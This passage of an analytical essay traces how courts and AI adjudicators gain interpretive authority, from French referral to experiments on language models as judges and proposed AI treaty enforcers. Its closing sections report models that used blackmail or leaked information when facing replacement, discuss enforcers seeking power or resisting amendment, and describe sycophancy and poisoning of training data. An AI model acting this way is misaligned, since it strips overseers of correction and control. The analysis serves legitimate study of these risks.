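Compulsory referral took longer to disappear, because article 4 did not say whose view should prevail when the Court of Cassation and the appeal courts kept disagreeing. In 1800 lawmakers had all the court's sections sit together for its second ruling, hoping that appeal courts would then accept the ruling. In 1806 a third appeal court still sided with the first two. Successive laws gave the final decision to different bodies.

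| Law | Who settled the question after repeated disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1790 | The legislature, by a decree declaring what the law meant |
| 1807 | The government, through its Council of State |
| 1828 | The third appeal court for the case itself, with a clarifying law to follow |
| 1837 | The Court of Cassation, whose second ruling bound the next court |

The 1837 law ended referral and completed a reversal of the original plan. The court Robespierre had feared now had the last word on what the law meant in a disputed case, though the legislature could still change the law for the future.

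### Prussia's law commission

Prussia tried referral at about the same time, but its judges wrote to a commission of jurists and officials instead of an elected assembly. Under the Prussian code of 1794, a judge who was unsure what a law meant had to ask the commission, without naming the parties, and follow its answer. If he could find no law that covered the case, he had to decide it from the code's general principles and report the gap afterwards.

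This was a better design because experts could answer more quickly than a parliament, and a missing rule did not hold up the case. Even so, Prussian judges ended up interpreting the code themselves. An order of 1798 seems to have ended the duty to refer after only four years, though DIKÈ's collection follows the French jurist François Gény in dating the courts' full independence to a royal rescript of 1840.

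### When treaty parties keep the last word

Modern treaties sometimes reserve interpretation to the governments that signed them. Members of the WTO, for example, have the exclusive power to adopt binding interpretations of its agreements, but they appear never to have used it.

In 1999, during a dispute over bananas, the European Communities asked for an interpretation of whether a government that had won a case could retaliate before a panel had checked whether the loser had complied. The members did not adopt one. In later disputes, the governments involved agreed on the order of these steps case by case.

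An interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members. That threshold is high but reachable, since more than three-quarters back the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats. In practice members almost always decide by consensus, and most disputed readings help some members at the expense of others.

Even when members agree, an adjudicator may have to decide what their agreement means. In 2001 trade ministers declared that governments should normally allow at least six months before a new technical regulation takes effect. Indonesia later challenged an American ban on clove cigarettes that had taken effect after three months. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the ministers' declaration was not a binding interpretation, because they had not followed the required procedure. But it still relied on the declaration as evidence of what the members had agreed the treaty meant.

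The North American Free Trade Agreement shows that such a power can work. In 2001 the trade ministers of Canada, Mexico and the United States issued a short note limiting what "fair and equitable treatment" of foreign investors required, and the treaty made the note binding on tribunals. Agreement was easier because only three governments were involved and all three were worried about losing to investors. But they were also potential defendants rewriting the test for their own liability. One tribunal that had already ruled against Canada complained that the note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation, then found that Canada had broken the treaty even on the narrower reading.

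Referring questions back to the parties is therefore most likely to work when there are few questions, the parties want the same answer, and somebody can decide the case if they fail to agree. Drafters could require an AI enforcer to refer questions back in the same way, but a treaty with sixty members would be more like the WTO than the three-country agreement.

### Judges who asked for less power

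The French experiment supports part of the demand account. People disputing a farm or an inheritance needed an answer, and when the legislature was slow they got one from a minister's advisers, a committee without authority, or a judge. Demand explains why somebody gained influence over the meaning of the law, but not why the courts eventually kept it, since others had much of that influence for several years.

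In 1801, several appeal courts asked for less discretion than lawmakers wanted to give them in the draft code, which is evidence against the idea that judges always seek power. But caution could also serve a judge's self-interest, because referring a hard question to the legislature avoids both the work and the blame of deciding it. Belleau attributes the judges' attitude partly to their memories of the Terror, when officials watched them closely, and Halpérin describes how the government removed 26 members of the Tribunal of Cassation, a majority, in September 1797. Not all the courts were reluctant. The Paris court proposed its own version of the rule against refusing to judge.

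The Tribunal of Cassation was more willing to see judges make law. It defended case law as a necessary supplement to legislation, and by punishing referrals it kept questions in courts whose judgments it could annul. The appeal court at Bordeaux complained that the tribunal was already becoming an appeal court over all the others. Three of the code's four drafters held posts at the tribunal, as its president, one of its judges and the government's commissioner. They may have sincerely believed that people deserved a decision, but their institution also stood to gain from article 4. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to turn demand away, but it does not show what would have happened if nobody in the courts had wanted to meet that demand.

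## How AI systems behave when asked to decide disputes

The French deputies wanted judges who would apply the text of a law and add nothing to it. In experiments, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have come closer to this ideal than human judges, at least when the text of the law settled the dispute. When it didn't, their decisions depended on which model was judging, which side argued better and sometimes which side's argument came first.

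### Cases with a right answer

Two of these experiments come from the legal scholar Eric Posner (the judge discussed earlier is Richard Posner) and his co-author Shivam Saran. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, and others received one that did not. In some versions the general was a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

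The judges gave little weight to the precedent and tended to favour the remorseful defendant, although remorse had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the remorse, as law students had done in the same experiment. In the working-paper version, *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran report that they tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide like the human judges.

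Respect for precedent could either limit or entrench an adjudicator's authority. It would make it hard to argue GPT-4o out of an established reading. But once GPT-4o adopted a new reading, later parties could rely on it, which is how rulings become rules in Stone Sweet's theory.

Posner and Saran (2026) then tried a more ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*. A passenger sues her friend after a car crash, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. She can collect all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge has to decide which law applies. In half the versions the case is in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the crash happened. In the others it is in South Dakota, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took this to mean the state where both people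 lived.

GPT-5 gave the answer the experiment's designers considered correct in all 200 runs. The 61 US federal judges who had decided the same case gave the correct answer 52 percent of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the Kansas cap, since only 31 percent of them applied it, though the law called for it in 46 percent of their cases. They had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they might do better in a real courtroom.

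Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, while older models scored between 50 and 92 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. From the total score alone, this fixed preference could look like guessing.

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges may be smaller than it appears from these figures, because Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The standard let judges weigh several connections to each state, and even consider which state had the better law. One judge chose Kansas law partly because the driver rented the car there and the passenger was treated there.

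GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 South Dakota runs, in effect turning a flexible standard into a fixed rule. If an AI enforcer treated the phrase "networked to perform workloads together" in the same way, companies would soon know what it meant, even though the drafters had never settled its meaning. The enforcer could make law simply by being consistent, even if it had no ambition to.

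### Following the text or pursuing justice

How strictly a model applies legal rules also depends on its instructions. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. They ran six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, in which a legal rule conflicted with the fair result in a particular case. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just.

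If newer models behave in the same way, whoever writes an enforcer's instructions will have more control over how it interprets a treaty than governments have had over judges. An enforcer told to "apply the text" should stay close to what the parties wrote, while one told to "achieve the treaty's purpose" could interpret it broadly from the first case. Many treaties would include both instructions, and it is hard to predict from these results what a model would do then.

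Katz and Zamir also found that precedents had little effect on the models, which seems to conflict with GPT-4o's behaviour in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps the precedent in that appeal supplied the missing rule, whereas a model that already has a clear rule doesn't need another case that applies it.

Newer models do not all err towards rigidity. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis*. For each, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances and one that relied on legal grounds the record did not support. The researchers gave 128 cases to several models and checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome most resembled.

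| Model | Closest to the court's judgment | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four models are commercial, and 39 of their 53 mistakes were too rigid. The other three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 125 of their 185 mistakes resembled the unsupported judgment. An adjudicator that relies on unsupported grounds is more likely to impose duties that nobody agreed to. This could matter for a treaty, because governments that distrust one another may prefer a model they can run and inspect. But the open-weight models were also less accurate, so the difference probably reflects ability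 more than openness. The comparison covers outcomes and sentences, not reasoning, and the commercial models made so few mistakes that their pattern could change with a larger sample.

### Leanings without self-interest

Knowing that a model follows clear rules doesn't help much in predicting what it will do when the law leaves a choice. In a well-known example from contract law, a supplier has promised goods to one buyer, and a second buyer offers so much more that the supplier could compensate the first in full and still profit. Lawyers disagree about whether the supplier should break the contract.

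Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. In the basic version of the experiment, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than judging a dispute. Neither model stood to gain from its answer, so a model can have a strong leaning without any self-interest.

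The parties to an agreement would therefore choose a leaning when they chose a model, as governments do when they appoint a judge. They would be setting *q*, the chance of a broad ruling in the odds formula for broad readings, though they might not know its value. Replacing the model with a newer version could change *q* all at once, while a court rarely changes that suddenly when its judges retire one at a time.

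A leaning can also affect how a model weighs the arguments it receives. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate how persuasive a text is. It attributes 88 percent of the failures analysed to inflated ratings that depended on the model's own beliefs, and it found the same problem when models judged debates. A model that had absorbed the view that large computing clusters are dangerous might sincerely find the case for a broad cluster clause more convincing. This would be ambition in the sense of a view about what the agreement is for.

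In ordinary contracts, models may need such views less often than lawyers have assumed. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and several language models 88 percent. If a model can recover what the parties would have written, filling the gap adds little that they did not want.

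The models did much worse when the parties had agreed to something unusual, with an accuracy of about 60 percent. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and only one-third from the contract's wording. A model that fills gaps using such expectations will tend to interpret unusual agreements as if they were more like normal ones. The first treaty on AI computing clusters would be unusual, with few agreements to compare it to. Some of its gaps would exist because governments could not agree, so there would be no hidden term to recover.

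Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties could write "Choice of Model" clauses into their contracts. This would at least make the choice deliberate and give the parties a reason to test each model's leanings first.

### The stronger advocate

A model with no fixed view on a question may adopt the view of whichever side argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so competent lawyers could defend either result.

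Suttle and Lillis had four models act as advocates and write arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Another group of models, in 20 different set-ups, then acted as judges. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won half the time if argument quality made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

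Swapping the order of the arguments changed the result in 11 to 58 percent of trials. The table shows six of the judges. Its last two columns come from a separate test in which a judge heard only one side.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins in the most uneven pairing | Result changed when the order changed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument | Decision changed when the argument answered the judge's own ruling |
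|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model run here with minimal reasoning, appears the most independent in the first column only because it was poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Swapping the order changed most of its decisions. The larger commercial models seem to have had leanings of their own, though a good advocate could still change their decisions.

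Litigants therefore matter more than they would before a judge with settled opinions. Suppose the side that wants broad readings always has the stronger advocate, so that *q* rises from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.58 and 0.71. If litigants challenge narrow readings four times as often as broad ones, the long-run share of broad readings rises from 80 percent to between 85 and 91 percent. If governments have the stronger advocates and want to keep their freedom, the share falls. The advantage should shrink if both sides can hire the same model to argue for them.

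Repeat players could also gain by tailoring their arguments to the enforcer's model. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare the advocates' arguments, and the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, although the judge models consistently rated it the least persuasive. The models were apparently responding to something the graduates did not notice. A government or company with a copy of the enforcer's model could privately test hundreds of versions of an argument and submit the one that worked best.

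Litigants gain little by asking a formalist adjudicator for more than the text provides, but a persuadable one rewards them for a good argument. The findings that AI systems are formalist and that they are persuadable are compatible because they concern different cases. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent when the materials pointed to an answer, whereas Suttle and Lillis tested persuadability on questions that had divided appeal judges. If Priest and Klein are right that people settle the obvious disputes, an AI enforcer would mostly hear contested questions like these, and its persuadability would matter more than its formalism.

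Human judges who use AI may strengthen this selection. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman suggest in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that judges will turn to it mainly in hard cases. Their example is Kevin Newsom, an American appeal judge who spent hours thinking and consulted several dictionaries without settling whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and then asked chatbots.

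Formalism might still influence which arguments succeed. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, submissions that relied mainly on the text won more often than those based mainly on the law's purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may appeal to purpose when the text is against them, so the purpose arguments may have lost because the cases behind them were weak. If models do prefer textual arguments, litigants who want a broad reading will learn to present it as a matter of wording. They would argue that two sites are plainly "networked" and leave out what the treaty was meant to prevent.

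### Agreement with whoever is asking

The last two columns of the table come from a test of what happens when only one party speaks. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. In one version the argument was part of a fresh request, and in the other it was a user's reply to the model's decision.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11 percent of the time in the first version and 55 percent in the second. Both versions gave it the same argument, but in the second a user disagreed with it, which accounts for the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, which models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its decision in the second version. Suttle and Lillis think a hearing with two parties largely removes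 the problem, because the model cannot agree with both.

The design of the proceedings could therefore matter as much as the choice of model. An enforcer that only decided disputes would usually hear both sides. But companies would also want to ask it in advance whether a planned link between two sites was allowed, and inspectors whether they could investigate one. If the enforcer tended to agree with whoever asked, it would read the rules narrowly for companies and broadly for inspectors. Both would have good reason to keep asking, and the enforcer would settle more questions, but its answers would contradict one another until someone brought a proper dispute.

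### Different answers to the same question

A model's reading of a legal text can change for reasons unrelated to the law, even without an argument from either side. In a study by Carissa Chen, 16 commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answered 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal texts. The study covered more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School. The same product could give a different answer a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also affected the answers, so that telling a model red is the best colour influenced whether it classed a tomato as a vegetable.

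Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found that models' decisions varied much less than people's. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can answer consistently when given the same wording many times and still change its answer when the wording or the model's version changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to Suttle and Lillis's cases 97 percent of the time when it was given no arguments, but swapping the order of two arguments changed its result in 18 percent of trials.

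Unstable readings could increase demand for rulings. A company that lost over its two sites could rephrase the facts and try again, and its competitors could not be sure the earlier answer would protect them. In Priest's model, disagreement about who will win stops people from settling. But if answers varied too much, people might stop treating them as precedent. Chen also found that many models agreed on clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle, so the instability probably affects hard questions most.

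### Answering questions the text leaves open

A cautious adjudicator could limit its authority by saying that the text does not settle a question and sending the question back to the parties. Most of these experiments gave the models no such option. Posner and Saran asked their models to choose between Kansas and Nebraska, Arbel and Hoffman asked theirs to supply the missing term, and Suttle and Lillis told theirs to end with the name of the party that should win. The models had to decide, as judges must under article 4 of the French Civil Code.

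AI models told to decide questions that had divided experienced judges nearly always named a winner. Suttle and Lillis discarded only 35 of about 24,000 trials because the model had not clearly named one, and all 35 involved small models. This shows that an instruction to decide is enough to get an answer, but not that the models would have answered if they had been free to decline. Parties who want an enforcer to refer open questions back to them would have to say so in its instructions and then test whether it does.

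A better test would mix clauses that settle the question with clauses that don't, and let the model reply that the text gives no answer. Researchers could then add a party who presses for an answer and measure how often the model gives one anyway. They could also ask the model whether it has the power to order an inspection that the treaty does not mention. The experiments so far fixed the question in advance, so they provide little evidence of how a model would interpret the limits of its own mandate.

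### An arbitrator with few customers

AI adjudicators with a formal mandate have not yet received many disputes outside the laboratory. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes based only on documents, and both parties have to opt in, according to the lawyer Dominic Sinnott. The system analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the award. In a fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) says that the AI does not decide cases on its own.

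The fact sheet promises savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. These figures can't describe completed cases, because the fact sheet dates from October 2025, before the launch. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, although the association expected to extend it to other kinds of dispute later that year.

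Low cost and a respected sponsor were not enough to create demand in the first few months. Both sides must agree to use the process, which is probably an obstacle because a party that benefits from delay has no reason to choose a faster process. A treaty that made its AI enforcer compulsory would remove this obstacle, as the WTO did by making its dispute settlement system compulsory.

Human review may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Nielsen and colleagues point out that seeing any single answer, even a bad one, can anchor a lawyer's thinking. They also cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges reached a decision and then asked a language model to justify it. In such a court, the judges decide who wins, but the AI writes the reasons that later parties follow.

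In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons AI systems give actually motivate their decisions. If they don't, an AI enforcer would be harder to predict, but the reasons it gives could still become rules.

### Asking Grok who is right

People ask AI systems for verdicts in large numbers when asking is free, gets an instant answer and needs nobody else's consent. On the social network X, any user can tag Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, and it will usually reply in public within seconds, though nobody gave it the job of settling arguments. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how people request verification online, cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

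*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the first three months after X introduced the feature in March 2025. Almost 80 percent of the requests came in the middle of an existing conversation. About 18 percent asked Grok to verify something, and another 12.5 percent were classed as debate, which covers questions such as "Who is right?" That category also includes requests for supporting arguments and for Grok's opinion on whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer, so only some of these requests involve real disputes.

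These figures support the idea that people may seek a verdict from a third party that has no mandate to give one. The Committee of Legislation in revolutionary France received similar requests, but the judges and mayors who wrote to it had practical decisions to make, whereas most people on X can read Grok's answer and carry on arguing.

By the three measures of authority, Grok answers a great many questions but has little visible influence beyond the people who ask. Bobek and colleagues found that its replies typically reached small audiences and did not predict whether X's users would later attach a correction to the post. More than three-quarters of the people who used it did so only once, so few were repeat players with an interest in building up a body of answers. Grok also generally replies only when someone tags it.

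Grok's accuracy does not obviously explain this. *Fact-check?* compared Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. A verdict from Grok or a fact-checker is unlikely to end an argument over posts that divide professionals this much.

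A more basic difficulty is that the two sides have not chosen Grok together. One user summons it, sometimes just to mock the other, who never agreed to accept its answer. People who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If each side prefers its own adjudicator, even millions of questions may not give either system authority over both sides.

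## Whether an AI enforcer without self-interest would gain authority

Grok has little authority over two people arguing on X, partly because only one of them asked for its judgment. But the parties to an AI-enforced agreement would choose their adjudicator together. Several recent proposals for such systems differ mainly in what the system could do to someone who disagreed with it.

In the most modest proposals, an AI system applies the rules to its own conduct. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for AI agents that obey human laws even when their users would prefer otherwise. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, extends the idea to states, whose agents would carry out their government's instructions unless these broke a designated treaty. The agents would constantly have to interpret the treaty, but their interpretations would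 bind nobody else. The states could also set up a human tribunal whose case law the agents would follow.

Other proposals let the system judge people. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes contracts that send disputes to AI adjudicators, which take evidence from both sides, explain their conclusions and, where possible, carry out the remedy. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate, and AI systems help enforce the agreement.

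*Freeing Thucydides*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that rival states might give an AI system control of their weapons, because a state that keeps its own army can always break its promises. Such an arrangement could last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve detailed goals, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years.

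AI enforcers are appealing partly because they might lack a judge's personal motives. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes using AI to check whether a judge's ruling plausibly follows from precedent or serves her own ends. It calls letting the AI decide cases itself the "obvious final stage", though it says there are reasons to keep human judges.

### Taking self-interest out of the process

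If the judges of a human tribunal under the AI treaty lost all interest in their income, power, reputation and leisure, and nothing else changed, litigants would still bring cases for their own reasons. A company that wants to link two computing sites needs to know whether the link is legal, no matter who decides. Replacing the judges with a machine might deter some litigants, but Arbel and Hoffman think AI arbitration is easier to accept than an AI court, because parties at least nominally choose arbitration and some disputes are too small to justify anything slower.

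The tribunal would also still have to fill gaps. Under international law's principle of effectiveness, as *Treaty-Following AI* explains it, an interpreter who can read a treaty in two ways should prefer the reading that lets the treaty have its proper effects. In the two-city case, this favours treating the sites as one cluster, because otherwise companies could avoid the limit by dividing their chips between sites. A system with no wish for power could therefore reach the broad reading just by following the rules that human judges are supposed to follow.

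AI judges with no reputation to protect would have less reason to explain their decisions, but a treaty can require explanations. Even without explanations, AI agents might create something like precedent. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could direct each government's agents to treat the practice of other such agents as evidence of what the treaty means. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year. If one government's agents began treating sites that share data every week as a single cluster, other agents would soon find thousands of examples of that reading and could adopt it. This is meant to make readings converge, but they might converge on whichever one spread first, without anyone having to bring a case.

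An adjudicator without self-interest has one less reason to be cautious, so she may make rulings that people are less willing to obey. If Stone Sweet's merchant stopped caring about keeping her clients, she might order the dairy to pay the 80 she thinks right instead of a safer 60, and the dairy might refuse. A selfless adjudicator could gain authority more slowly than an ambitious one, unless she cared about keeping the system working or could collect the money herself.

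Litigants can also ask an adjudicator to rule on its own powers. Suppose a government asks the enforcer to order an inspection, and the treaty doesn't mention inspections. An ambitious judge would want to agree, but a system that decided by coin toss would also agree half the time. A government that was refused could ask again about another site, and the chance of at least one approval in three requests is 87.5 percent. If the enforcer treated that approval as a precedent but each refusal as limited to its facts, it would have gained the power to order inspections without seeking it. Drafters could prevent much of this by listing the enforcer's powers and having another body decide disputes about them.

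Courting cases is the part of the process that depends most on self-interest. A system with nothing to gain would have no reason to change its procedures to attract plaintiffs, as the judges in East Texas did, although the reasons it gave for its rulings might still attract them by accident. Its designers might also tell it to look for questions to rule on. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty's tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases to guide AI agents before a real problem occurs. This is a sensible safety measure, but it would also let the tribunal issue rulings without waiting for a real dispute.

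The enforcer would therefore probably settle more questions over time even without self-interest. Its influence beyond the parties is less certain, since other companies can follow its interpretations only if they know about them and the interpretations stay fairly stable. Its ability to act without being asked would depend mainly on the job the drafters gave it, although a ruling on inspections could expand that ability.

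### Cheap access

Fees, lawyers' bills and delays keep many disputes out of human courts. Forethought expects cheap AI arbitration to enable agreements that people now avoid because a dispute would cost too much. Anyone unhappy with a decision could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, pay more for human auditors, or eventually go to court. The system would also prevent some disputes by checking its understanding of a contract with both sides before they signed and by suggesting clearer wording. But people would probably make more agreements and litigate each one more readily.

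The coin-toss example shows how a larger caseload could change a treaty. The table gives the results if cheap access triples one or both of the rates at which litigants challenge the treaty's 1,000 open clauses.

| Who responds to cheap access | Narrow readings challenged each year | Broad readings challenged each year | Clauses read broadly after five years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
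| Nobody (the original example) | 20% | 5% | 39% | 80% |
| Everybody | 60% | 15% | 72% | 80% |
| Only those who want broad readings | 60% | 5% | 79% | 92% |
| Only those who want narrow readings | 20% | 15% | 35% | 57% |

If everybody responds equally, the treaty is read just as broadly in the end, but this happens much sooner. In the first year the enforcer hears 600 cases instead of 200. If governments reviewed the treaty every five years, they would find broad readings in 72 percent of the clauses at their first review, compared with 39 percent under a slower tribunal. Companies would already have built their networks around these readings, which would make the readings harder to reverse.

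Strong precedent slows this. If it blocked four of five changes, as in the earlier example, the five-year share at the tripled rates would be about 26 percent.

The end point depends on who starts bringing cases, as the formula for the odds of a broad reading implies. Large governments can already afford lawyers, so lower costs might matter most to small companies and campaign groups. Under the AI treaty, small companies would mostly challenge broad readings, and safety campaigners narrow ones. Cheap access could also help repeat players. A large company with AI lawyers could challenge the same reading every week, so a treaty might need a fee that rises with each new attempt.

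### Power as a means to compliance

An AI enforcer without self-interest may still have a reason to seek power. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps them achieve the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Suppose an enforcer's goal is to reduce violations of the AI treaty as far as possible. It detects 60 of every 100 violations now, and it would detect 90 if it could enter any building. It could serve its goal by interpreting the treaty to allow such entry, and by stopping the parties from weakening the treaty or replacing the enforcer. Such an enforcer would have ambition without self-interest, like a judge devoted to the common market, but its ambition could still push the system towards more power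 under almost any treaty.

*Treaty-Following AI* cites tests that fit the argument. In them, leading models used blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or when a company's goals changed, often against direct orders. The tests show that models can behave this way, but they give little idea of how often an enforcer would do so in ordinary work.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the theory by using decision theory to work out what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards preserving their desires, leaving less to chance and keeping later choices open, but no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. This weakens the general argument that AI would cause a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for the parties to a treaty, because an enforcer that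 left less to chance might prefer inspections to trust, and one that preserved its desires might resist amendments.

Whether an AI enforcer without self-interest would gain authority depends largely on what its designers tell it to do. *Treaty-Following AI* treats the treaty as a constraint, so an agent checks whether a proposed action is lawful and doesn't try to maximise compliance across the world. An adjudicator could likewise aim only to give the best answer to the question before it. This is harder for an enforcer that also monitors and punishes, because more power would usually help it do those jobs better. Separating the roles would reduce the risk of it gaining authority, but would lose some of the speed that makes an AI enforcer attractive.

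The parties would also want to be able to correct the system. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets its creators change its preferences. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* explains that researchers have regarded corrigibility as desirable but unnatural, because a rational agent should want to keep the preferences it has. An enforcer would have a reason to resist an amendment if it valued compliance with the treaty's original text, but not if it valued compliance with whatever the parties currently agreed. In the second case, it might still have to decide whether they had really agreed.

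### Leanings, developers and updates

A critic might say that trained leanings are preferences. Participants at a Cambridge workshop pointed out that designers have to decide whether a law-following system should interpret laws by their text or their purpose, and how it should settle trade-offs between groups such as consumers and corporations (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). These choices can be hard to see afterwards. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's answer about a contested word may look like a fact about language but contain a value judgement, and may leave out the rival readings the parties are arguing about.

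The critic is right that such a system has ambition in the broad sense, but favouring a result is different from favouring more power for itself. A model biased against large clusters might rule against the two-city company and still refuse to order inspections. Removing every bias would not stop its authority from growing, since the tribunal in the coin-toss example had none and its authority still grew.

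Governments may not want a neutral system. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that governments would probably prefer agents that took their interests into account when choosing among defensible readings of a treaty. If so, American agents might approve a link between two sites that Chinese agents treated as a violation. Conflicts like this would create new demand for a common adjudicator.

The people who train and update an enforcer could also bring self-interest back. A developer that earned a fee per case would have the same reason to please plaintiffs that English judges once had, and one with large government contracts would have a reason to please that government. Either could change the model to do this, without issuing a ruling that anybody could object to. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, by a political economist, opens with a 2017 email in which two of OpenAI's founders told Elon Musk it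 would be a bad idea to create a structure that let him become a dictator if he chose. The developer of a treaty enforcer would have much less power than a dictator, but the same advice applies, because the developer's good intentions would offer little protection if nobody else could check the system.

Outsiders might also try to influence the enforcer. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to affect what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 percent of the time. A government could flood the internet with commentary to make its own reading of the treaty look standard. Limiting the enforcer to approved sources would help, but someone would have to choose them.

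Before accepting an update, the parties could give the old and new versions the same disputes and compare their rulings, a protection that human courts can't offer. If the old version gave broad rulings in 50 percent of disputes and the new one in 60 percent, a test of about 400 disputes would usually reveal the change. But the test would be useless if the developer could train the model to recognise the test disputes, or if the version in use differed from the one tested.

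### Automatic enforcement and leaving the treaty

Human courts often need a compliance constituency, such as the patent offices that supported the Andean Tribunal, to make governments obey. Automatic enforcement might make such allies unnecessary. In one version of the scheme in *Farewell to Westphalia*, the parties also stake resources on their promises, so a breach could cost them money at once. According to the proposal, it is hard to see how disputes could begin when code carries out the agreement. But the two-city company would still dispute the code's definition of a cluster, perhaps after losing its money.

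People may tolerate strict rules partly because officials don't always enforce them. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI noted that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They also worried that automatic monitoring could make rarely enforced rules apply more aggressively than legislators intended. A government that dislikes one ruling by a human court can ignore it and obey the rest, as Britain did over prisoners' votes. Under automatic enforcement, it may have to accept every ruling or leave the system.

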